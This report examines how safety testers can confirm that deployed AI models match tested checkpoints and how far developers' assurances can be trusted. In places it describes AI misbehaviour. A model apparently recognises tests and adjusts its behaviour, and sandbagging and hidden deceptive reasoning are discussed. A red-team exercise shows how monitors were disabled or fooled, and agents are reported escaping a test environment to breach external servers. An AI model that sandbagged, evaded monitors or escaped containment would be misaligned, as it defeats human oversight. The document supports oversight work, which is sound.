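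If a developer served the original model but produced proofs with the whole-number version, the proofs would apply to a configuration that no customer uses. The tester would have to test the whole-number version, and the developer would have to serve it to customers. Solberg found that whole-number versions of Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two benchmarks of knowledge and mathematics, but those benchmarks don't measure refusals.

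Song designed FlashProve-Next to avoid this problem. It does not change the normal service and checks random samples of its calculations, allowing for small rounding differences. Its commitment covers the weights, hidden system prompts and the rule for choosing words. Song has proved complete replies only for very small models, chiefly one with 0.6 billion weights.

FlashProve-Next is designed to catch providers who save money by using a cheaper model, and its guarantee is too weak for some safety purposes. At the default setting, the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that replaces just under half of the tokens in every reply. Lowering that limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the cost about 6.6 times. Even then, it could still miss a change to a few tokens, which can turn a refusal into the start of a dangerous answer. The first version also leaves out separate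 models that filter replies, although a provider could commit to those individually.

Developers can reduce the computation by proving only some of a model's layers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) lets the checker choose how many, and includes one run on the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that instead reveals more to the checker. It commits to all of the model's intermediate results and then shows the checker a random few. For the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older system, zkLLM. But the checker also receives some of the weights each time, which the developer of a closed model would be reluctant to allow.

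A developer could also commit to every reply and prove only a random selection. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing bill. If the proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies all passed, a tester could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of replies came from another model. Someone other than the developer would have to choose which replies to prove, and only after the developer had committed to them.

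Xia and colleagues warn that a valid proof doesn't show that a large model did the work, because a provider could choose weights that make most of the large model's calculations pointless. This matters more to a customer paying for a large model than to a safety tester, whose findings apply to whatever weights it tested.

### Recomputing a sample of replies

A checker who has the weights can run the model again, but the second run rarely matches the first exactly, because of the same rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one large Qwen model on the same input, with randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers. The checker therefore has to decide whether a difference is small enough for rounding to explain.

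Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way many services pick words. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ*ᵢ. The service adds random noise *g*ᵢ, multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence. A checker that knows the seed can recreate the noise and calculate each token's total. It then subtracts the total of the token the service chose from the highest total. The result is zero if the checker would have chosen the same token.

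Suppose the checker's copy of the model gives "cat" a total of 5.2 and "dog" 5.1, but the service output "dog". Rounding could explain a difference of only 0.1. If "dog" instead has a total of 2.0, the service probably used another model or other settings. The checker averages these differences over many tokens.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the service was honest. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but detecting subtler changes took thousands. On the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion weights, the standard score could no longer reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the researchers accepted several kinds of hardware as honest. They didn't test whether the method can distinguish two neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, which is what a safety tester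 would most like to know.

The provider does no extra work, and the checker can process a finished reply several times faster than the model wrote it. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the provider must send a compact summary of the model's internal activity with its replies. TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, similarly records the 128 largest values in the model's final layer. In the hardest comparison, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to match Activation-DiFR's accuracy at 7.25 bytes.

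Token-DiFR closes a loophole in summaries of internal activity. A provider could generate a reply by any means, run the text through the promised model and send the resulting summary. The summary would be correct, but it would show only that the promised model had processed the text.

Recomputation requires the developer to give the checker the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden part) and the seed. Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders therefore can't use their methods on closed models. *Maverick* (2026), a system that shares its name with Meta's model, lets a customer check Llama 4 while storing 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights. But most of that data is the model's embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, so the developer still gives away some of the weights.

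A government institute might be able to protect a copy of a frontier model's weights, but a second copy gives thieves a second target. As a compromise, the developer could keep one sealed machine on its own premises, with an attestation that the machine holds the logged weights. The institute would buy replies through ordinary accounts and send them to the machine, which would recompute them and return only the scores. The developer would then need one attested machine instead of thousands, though it would have to store the seed and hidden prompt for every reply the institute might check.

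### Evidence of descent

Hashes don't help when the tested and released weights are meant to differ. Any further training changes the hash, and so does removing a model's refusals for the tester. The tester then wants to know whether one checkpoint came from the other and what the developer did in between.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model was derived from another. The test checks whether the two models' outputs are more similar than those of unrelated models, so the developer doesn't have to reveal anything. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights, it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it identified as related really were.

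The test is poorly suited to most disputes about tested models, because the tested and released versions are nearly always related. A checkpoint from three weeks before launch should pass, and so should one whose refusals the developer has since removed. The test would be more useful if a tester suspected that its safeguards-removed variant came from a different, weaker model family.

Training records can provide more detail if the developer logs a hash of each checkpoint during training, along with hashes of the data and settings. A checker can later pick a random stretch of training between two checkpoints, repeat it from the first, and see whether the result is close to the second. Rounding differences make this check statistical too, and the checker needs access to the training data, which developers guard closely.

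Zero-knowledge proofs can keep the data secret, but they are slow. According to Xia and colleagues, the VeriLoRA system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 200 steps, the length of a typical run in the experiments by Cao and colleagues, would take roughly 7 to 14 hours. Frontier developers use much larger models and do much more training.

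Committing to intermediate results during training and checking a sample afterwards adds less overhead. Xia and colleagues describe a system that records intermediate results during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of the work inside an enclave. It slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also needed 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples.

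Some so-called proofs of training don't establish a model's descent. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. The main calculations took about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model and 512 tokens. Such a proof usefully ties a result to a hash, but it doesn't show how the developer made the checkpoint.

Enclaves may be the most practical way to verify safeguards-removed variants. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol has an optional first step in which an enclave compresses the original model and publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the original and compressed versions. They note that the same step could cover fine-tuning. A developer could load the launch checkpoint and its recipe for removing refusals into an enclave, which would give the tester evidence that the variant was made from that checkpoint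 using that recipe.

The table compares the methods at the largest model size for which there are results.

| Method | Largest model | Measured overhead | What the developer reveals | What the checker still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attestation**, Schnabl and colleagues | 8 billion weights, compressed | 2.2 times the cost of an ordinary processor, 48 times that of a GPU | Hashes, and the serving software | The hardware maker and the physical security of the machine |
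| **Zero-knowledge proof**, FlashProve | 400 billion | 71 to 93 times | A commitment to the weights | The proof software, and that customers get the whole-number version |
| **Recomputation**, Token-DiFR | 30 billion | None for the developer; the checker processes each sampled reply again | Weights, full prompts and seeds | That the weights it holds are the tested ones, and that the sample is typical |
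| **Proof of fine-tuning**, VeriLoRA | 13 billion | About 1,000 times | Commitments to the weights and data | That the developer serves the resulting checkpoint |
| **Provenance test**, Nikolić and colleagues | 4 billion | No extra work for the developer | Nothing beyond ordinary access | That similar answers mean shared descent |

### Where the protocol breaks

Hashing the weights isn't enough to prove that the product being served is the one that was tested. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would have the same weight hash, even though Opus 4.8 answers most of the hacking requests sent to Fable. A customer who checked only that hash might assume a tester's findings about one product applied to the other. The log would also need entries for the filters, the routing rules and every model that might answer.

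Some parts of a configuration change with every request. For example, a system prompt may contain the date or the customer's name. The developer can commit to the prompt template and the rules for filling it in. No commitment can cover the web pages that the model reads during a conversation.

Compressing a model for serving changes its hash. An attested conversion shows where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the original. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the compressed Llama answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model, though part of that gap came from a shorter context window. Testing the compressed model is safer if that is what customers will get.

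A large service may also run partly on machines that can't produce attestations. A developer might introduce attestation on its newest hardware first and send overflow traffic to older machines at busy times. It could also attest every reply to accounts it recognises as belonging to testers, and almost no replies to other accounts. Unattested replies don't prove that the developer used a different model, but testers can't assume that the test result covers them.

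The most serious weakness arises when the developer runs the attestation system itself. Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that attestation offers no protection against a provider that controls the whole system. Google's Private AI Compute, a service for processing users' data privately, comes close to this. According to noze, the service checks each machine against "internal reference values" before giving it credentials, and the models run on Google's own chips. That may be a sensible way to keep intruders out, but if Google were the company under test, an outsider would be relying on Google for the model, the hardware and the list of approved software.

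An attestation is stronger evidence if the tester keeps the approved hashes itself and a company other than the developer makes the chip that signs it. The tester should also send a fresh random number for the enclave to include in its signed statement. Otherwise the developer could record a genuine attestation in March and replay it in April.

### Checks by ordinary customers

A tester can check only the replies it receives. If 2% of replies lack valid evidence, a tester that examines 50 has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. If 1,000 customers each examine one reply, somebody will almost certainly find one. Customers also reach parts of the service that a tester may never see, such as other countries, other types of account and busy hours. Most customers would never check a hash by hand, so the software they use to reach the model would have to do it automatically.

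A developer that can't tell which customers are checking has to give all of them good evidence. Random checks are especially valuable for recomputation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that testers can already spot-check providers of open-weight models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the need for a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the correct model only at that setting, which few ordinary customers use.

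Customers should also check that the log they see matches the one the tester sees. Otherwise a developer could show the tester one list of hashes and everyone else another. Publishing the log in several places that the developer doesn't control would make this much harder.

Bad evidence is more useful to an investigator than missing evidence. A customer can pass on a signed reply that refers to an unlogged model, and anyone can verify the signature. A customer who received no evidence can't prove it, and a network fault might be to blame. Many similar reports from one region would still be worth investigating, particularly if the developer published a record of its outages, as Song proposes, so that investigators could compare the two.

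None of this works for models that a developer uses only internally, because there are no outside customers to check the replies. Employees could run the same software, but they would need a safe way to report what they found.

### What is in use and what is a prototype

Hardware attestation is the only one of these methods that a major developer is known to run in a large commercial service. Google uses it to protect users' data. Ristea and Mavroudis say that the key management needed to bind replies to a tested configuration at commercial scale doesn't yet exist for AI systems. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose software matches an approved measurement. According to noze, they described it as "just a sketch".

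Recomputation can already be used on open-weight models. Karvonen and colleagues have released software for it that works with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and have tried it on companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B.

Zero-knowledge proofs are still experimental. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes FlashProve as a prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The code for both FlashProve and Sable is public. The startup Attestable has announced much faster proofs, at 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model on one H100. But noze found in August 2026 that Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement.

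A dated log of hashes needs no new research and very little computing. By itself it wouldn't show which model answered a customer, but it would stop a developer from changing its account of what it had submitted. If a court, an auditor or an employee later gained access to the stored checkpoints, they could hash the files and find out which one the developer had promised the institute.

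## Checking what developers tell testers

A hash can show which checkpoint a developer handed over, but not how the developer trained it, whether the developer already has a stronger model, or whether it intends to release this one. Testers mostly have to ask the developer about these things and then decide how far to believe the answers.

Training history is hard to check because reasoning that shows no deception could come from an honest model or from one that learned in training to hide its deception.

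A tester also can't observe a model it doesn't have. In its updated review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR noted that the report made claims only about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither document applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April. Anthropic had disclosed that limit, but if it had kept a stronger model secret, the review would have had the same gap and readers would not have known. METR made some allowance for this possibility when it forecast OpenAI's progress after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, by assuming that OpenAI might have been using similarly capable models internally for some time before the release.

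A developer that tells testers a checkpoint is the release candidate is partly describing its plans, which may change. METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations date from 23 September and concern a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". A developer could change the model it intends to release in those nearly seven weeks without having lied.

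### The assurance checklist

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 shows the limits of a tester's own evidence. According to the system card, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of deliberate underperformance. METR's staff also read some of the reasoning themselves and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test and changed its approach. METR thought a sufficiently capable model could fake its results, but that doing so undetected would require an unlikely jump in abilities or much less faithful reasoning text. METR asked OpenAI for background information to judge whether such a jump had occurred.

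OpenAI published a summary of its answers, which METR calls an assurance checklist:

| OpenAI's statement about GPT-5 | What it supports | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| **It did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities.** | Low scores reflect real limits. | The model may be able to do much more than METR measured. |
| **It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.** | Clean reasoning is evidence of good conduct. | The 789 reviewed runs lose much of their value. |
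| **The measured capabilities fit the increase in training compute.** | There was no hidden jump in the ability to deceive testers. | METR's argument that the model couldn't fake its results weakens. |
| **It knew no particular reason why the reasoning would be harder to monitor than METR assumed.** | METR's monitor worked about as well as expected. | The monitor may have missed misbehaviour. |
| **It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results.** | METR's tests were not a fluke. | OpenAI's internal results might overturn the conclusion. |
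| **It knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improve performance.** | METR got close to the best the company could get. | METR tested a weaker system than the one OpenAI could run. |

One false answer would not necessarily invalidate the whole evaluation. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to hide its reasoning, the model would still have completed the tasks METR saw it complete, but METR would have lost much of its reason to think it couldn't do more.

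The answers also contain qualifiers that limit what they cover. A company that never ran a relevant test can truthfully say it knows of no contradicting evidence. A statement about "direct" training pressure doesn't cover indirect pressure, such as rewarding answers in a way that happens to favour discreet reasoning.

OpenAI's wording had changed when METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI had said it knew of no techniques that drastically improved GPT-5's performance, but for the new model it said it had shared any such techniques with METR, so some may have existed. In METR's summary of the answers, the line about monitoring still refers to GPT-5's reasoning instead of the new model's. This is probably a copying error, and METR received more detail than it published, but an assurance that names the wrong model would be awkward to rely on in a dispute.

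A checklist is much better at catching oversights than deceit, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has an undisclosed problem, and that a developer with no problem always gives a clean answer. An honest developer with a problem might still give a clean answer 5% of the time, through ignorance or a misunderstanding, so a clean answer would lower the chance of a problem to about 0.6%. A developer determined to hide the problem might give a clean answer 80% of the time, which would lower the chance only to about 8%.

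### When the answers become the main evidence

METR has since given developers' answers more weight. Its pilot study in early 2026 drew on statements by the four companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* (2026) adds that METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. METR partly checked this conclusion by testing models on four benchmarks with their reasoning switched off, but nobody can run a similar test on what a company intended during training.

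When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on background knowledge about trends and earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research and development. METR supplemented this with only a small number of its own tests, run over 10 business days.

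There are good reasons to work this way. METR could not have run 212 benchmarks in that time, and a company sees its model doing far more varied work than any outsider can set up. But Anthropic's scores are now the main evidence rather than a supporting check, so an error in them would do more damage. A tester can reduce this risk by reproducing a random sample of the scores. If 21 of the 212 were badly wrong, rerunning 20 would give about an 89% chance of finding at least one. The developer would have to supply its settings and should not learn which scores the tester will check until it has submitted them all.

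### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also writes its own reports arguing that its models pose little catastrophic risk, and METR reviews parts of them. The first, which METR assessed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's access has varied a lot since then:

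| Review published | What Anthropic had written | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| **28 October 2025** | Pilot report on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, with other material |
| **12 March 2026** | Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | An unredacted version, and a revised text |
| **8 May 2026** | Section of the February report on AI automating research | Answers to over two dozen questions and a draft internal review |
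| **20 October 2026** | Section of the August report on misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| **5 November 2026** | Section of the August report on AI automating research | The private report and extensive internal data |

A review of a document can become outdated, like a test of a model. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both the 11 February version of Anthropic's public report and a text it received on 3 March, because it expected Anthropic to revise the report to resemble the later text. It promised another review if the final wording differed enough to change its opinion. METR (2026) made the same promise in May.

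The October review could test Anthropic's argument but few of its facts. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer with this much access can notice that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence given, but would probably miss a false statement that fits the argument. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

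The November review found a discrepancy that readers of the public report could not have noticed. In that report, published in August, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

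The public sentence was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated the acceleration by omitting Anthropic's own doubt about whether the figure was really below 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

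On the same day, METR published a wider assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

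This estimate covers every cause of faster progress, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in its benchmark analysis. These figures are too uncertain to show that Anthropic's August estimate was wrong. The case that the public report understated the acceleration is stronger because it comes mainly from comparing two versions of one report.

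Outsiders can't reproduce most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These terms are better than those in the spring pilot, when a company could drop out silently. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

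When METR published its first review in October 2025, it acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review, and it expected verification to become more important. A developer could game a review by choosing what to show, for example by sharing every document about a successful experiment and none about a failed one. Having reviewers inside the company for eleven weeks makes this harder, because more people would have to keep their accounts consistent, but the developer could still do it unless the reviewers can search the company's records themselves.

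### Trying to break the thing described

Testers can check a claim about a running system more easily than one about past training, because they can attack the system. Developers say they monitor their AI agents for serious misbehaviour. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic in early 2026 playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But if Anthropic had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as it could monitor an AI's reasoning, it would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

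Simply asking Anthropic whether it monitored its agents would have produced a true answer but revealed much less than the exercise did. The exercise covered only a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems, so it provides no assurance about the rest. METR's *Updates* lists a similar test of OpenAI, published on 22 October, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the company's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

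Testers can check some claims about the past indirectly. If a developer says it never trained on a model's reasoning, the tester can ask for the code that calculated the rewards and compare it with logs from dates the tester picks at random. The tester can also put the same question separately to the people who ran the training. Producing false records that agree with each other is much more work than giving a single false answer.

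### Terms that nobody outside can read

Outsiders can judge whether a developer kept an agreement only if they know its terms. The terms of the Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced models are very difficult for outsiders to learn. A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

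According to The Next Web, the benchmarks for measuring cyber abilities are classified, and so is the threshold for which models the framework covers. Officials share the threshold with developers "as appropriate". The framework itself isn't classified, but an official said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some details of the framework leaked, and Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art". It excludes models with downloadable weights. Companies may not have a reliable record of the terms either. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that they had commented on a draft, but that by September even those involved were essentially relying on memory.

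If a company gives the government access to a new model twelve days before releasing it to other partners, the public can't tell whether that is generous, normal or a breach. The June executive order allows access for up to 30 days, but the public can't see the specific terms. A company that submits nothing may have a model that falls below the secret threshold. If a company retrains its model after the test, outsiders don't know whether it promised to report that. A journalist could report any of these events, but not whether the company had broken its word.

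Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, since a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn what officials fear most. Neither risk explains why the government can't publish how long access lasts or what happens when a model changes. Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor reported that some in the industry were concerned that companies left out of the briefings might not opt in because they knew too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the plan a "de facto licensing regime".

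### Putting access on the record

Developers and testers could avoid much of this by publishing their access terms and then, for each test, a short statement of what happened that both sides sign. It would record:

- the hash or other identifier of each checkpoint, and whether the developer planned further training
- the dates of access, the usage limits and any interruptions
- which information came from the developer, and what the tester verified
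- whether the company had a more capable model at the time, even if it could give no details
- who could edit, redact or veto the findings, and whether anyone did
- each request that the developer refused, with its reason

Published reports already include some of this information. In its report on Mythos 5.1, METR stated how long it had access, listed Anthropic's contributions, and disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR approved the final text. But each report includes different details, so readers can't easily compare them.

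It is better for both sides to sign the statement, because either could otherwise dispute the other's account later. A developer willing to deceive a tester might also sign a false statement, but it would then have made a specific claim on a specific date, which a later leak or court case could contradict. The statement should also require the developer to correct it promptly, since a true answer can become false within a week.

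The tester and the developer would need to log requests as they happen. If the tester writes them down only after a dispute, the developer can deny having received them. A log would show, for example, that a tester asked for log-probabilities on day one and was refused on day eight, too late to change its plans. Some requests would reveal trade secrets, so the public version might list only "training information, refused, commercial confidentiality". Refusal counts alone can mislead, because a tester that asks for everything will get more refusals than one that asks for very little. METR's review of the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, its open-weight model, is a modest precedent. In October 2025 METR published details of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up.

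Testers can also check a statement by interviewing staff, provided that the testers choose whom to interview and the employees' managers aren't in the room. Interviews work better for facts than for estimates. An engineer can say whether a training run rewarded a certain behaviour, but people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment, experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. METR also questioned the staff-survey evidence in Anthropic's February report, because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

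### Insiders and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may know that a developer gave a tester a false answer even when no outsider could find out. Whether they speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter a week later denying they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

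OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not explain in more detail what the researchers had done.

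Korbak said he was told he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

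These accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the employer has forbidden, and an employer can enforce a real rule more harshly against people it finds inconvenient. The messages, the exact policy and OpenAI's treatment of similar cases would help to settle the dispute, but none of them appears in the public accounts.

The dismissals could harm outside testing even if OpenAI was right. Employees who can't tell which conversation with METR got Korbak fired have a reason to tell METR less. The researchers wrote that communications about the firings had already made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with each tester and whom to ask when they are unsure. It is unclear whether METR's work with the company stopped. The test of OpenAI's monitoring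 came out two weeks after the letter, but the testers may have done the work earlier.

Whistleblower law protects only some disclosures. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. They must believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a covered role who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

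If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A separate provision of California's labour code more broadly protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency or a supervisor.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law would therefore probably protect an employee who knew that the company had lied to a tester about such a risk and reported it to the attorney general, or to CAISI, since CAISI is part of a federal agency. The law does not list METR or AISI as recipients, so an employee who reports the lie directly to either of them may have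 no protection under SB 53, even if that tester was the one lied to.

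## From a suspicious signal to a justified finding

A warning from an employee, a gap in a system card and a flag from a statistical test can each make a tester suspicious, but any of them may have an innocent explanation. Before accusing a developer, the tester has to work out how likely a breach is, given all the evidence.

### Combining signals

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a developer has released a different model from the one it submitted. The tester compares the two models' outputs with a test that flags 90% of substitutions and 5% of honest developers. In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a substitution, and the test would flag 45 of them. It would also flag about 48 of the 950 honest developers. A flag therefore raises the probability of substitution from 5% to only about 49%.

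Further evidence is easier to add using odds. The tester starts with odds of 1 to 19 that there was a substitution. A flag is 18 times as likely if there was one (90% against 5%), so the odds become 18 to 19. The tester then sees that the developer advertises much higher coding scores than the tester measured, and judges this three times as likely if there was a substitution. If the two signals are independent, the odds rise to 54 to 19, or about 74%.

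Nobody knows how often developers substitute models, and the starting figure has a large effect on the result:

| Chance of substitution before the evidence | After the flag | After both signals |
|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 15% | 35% |
| **5%** | 49% | 74% |
| **20%** | 82% | 93% |

A flag is also weaker evidence when the test has low power. Gao and colleagues' test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time. A flag from a test that weak would raise a suspicion from 5% to 8%.

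The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, meaning that innocent causes of one don't also tend to produce the other. Lu and colleagues found a shared innocent cause when they switched off reasoning in an honest service. Three tests flagged the service in every audit: Gao and colleagues' test, IRIS, and a test that ranks a service's replies among genuine ones. A tester who treated these as independent flags, each 18 times as likely under substitution, would put the probability of substitution at 99.7%. But if one in ten honest developers switched reasoning off without mentioning it, at least 10% of honest developers would fail all three tests, and the true probability would be at most about 34%.

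Documents and news reports can also share a cause or a source. A hurried launch could explain a short test, a thin system card and a missing section on outside testing. Five articles that rely on one Financial Times story count as one signal.

The tester can avoid counting a cause twice by listing the plausible explanations and estimating how likely all the evidence would be under each one. Relying on the single best signal wouldn't work, because the best signal varies by model. After Lu and colleagues adjusted Gao and colleagues' test for all the authorised configurations, it perfectly separated five closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5, from their hardest substitutes, but it did worse than chance on Qwen3.5-27B.

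Even a 98% probability would apply only to the claim that the models differ. The developer may have told the tester about the change in an email that nobody passed on.

### A graded response

The certainty a tester needs depends on what it plans to do. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as keeping quiet about a real substitution, the tester should accuse only when the probability of a substitution exceeds 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. At 74%, it should keep investigating.

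The tester can stop vouching for its own result much sooner. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every finding come with explicit conditions and lapse automatically once those conditions no longer hold. At 49%, a tester could reasonably mark its result as "not confirmed for the released model" without accusing anyone.

The response could then have four steps:

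| Step | When to take it | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| **Query** | After any signal it can't explain | Asks what changed, when and why, and sets a date for the answer |
| **Repeat test** | If the answer doesn't account for the evidence | Uses new prompts and ordinary accounts, in the configuration the developer has described |
| **Request for records** | If the difference persists | Asks for checkpoint hashes, deployment logs and messages about the handover |
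| **Public note** | If the records confirm a breach, or the developer won't provide them | Publishes the evidence, the developer's reply and the findings that no longer apply |

The tester should collect some fresh answers before querying the developer, because a developer that knows about the problem could quietly fix it. The tester should then wait for the reply before designing the full repeat, since the reply may reveal an honest cause such as a new reasoning setting. If the tester reproduces that setting and the test still flags the model, the probability rises from 74% to about 98%. If the test no longer flags the model, the probability falls to about 23%. If the tester repeats the test without accounting for the setting, a second flag adds almost no evidence.

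A voluntary tester usually can't compel a developer to hand over records. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI auditors, like financial auditors, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and that an independent body settle disputes. Trade secrets can justify a refusal, so the tester could offer to let a third party inspect the records on the developer's premises. If the developer turned that down too, confidentiality would be a weaker explanation for the refusal.

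Before publication, the developer should be able to correct factual errors but not change the conclusion. The note should separate what the tester observed from what it inferred. The tester can support "the released model's answers differ from those of the checkpoint we tested" with its own data, but it would need documents or witnesses to support "the developer deceived us."

### The inspection game

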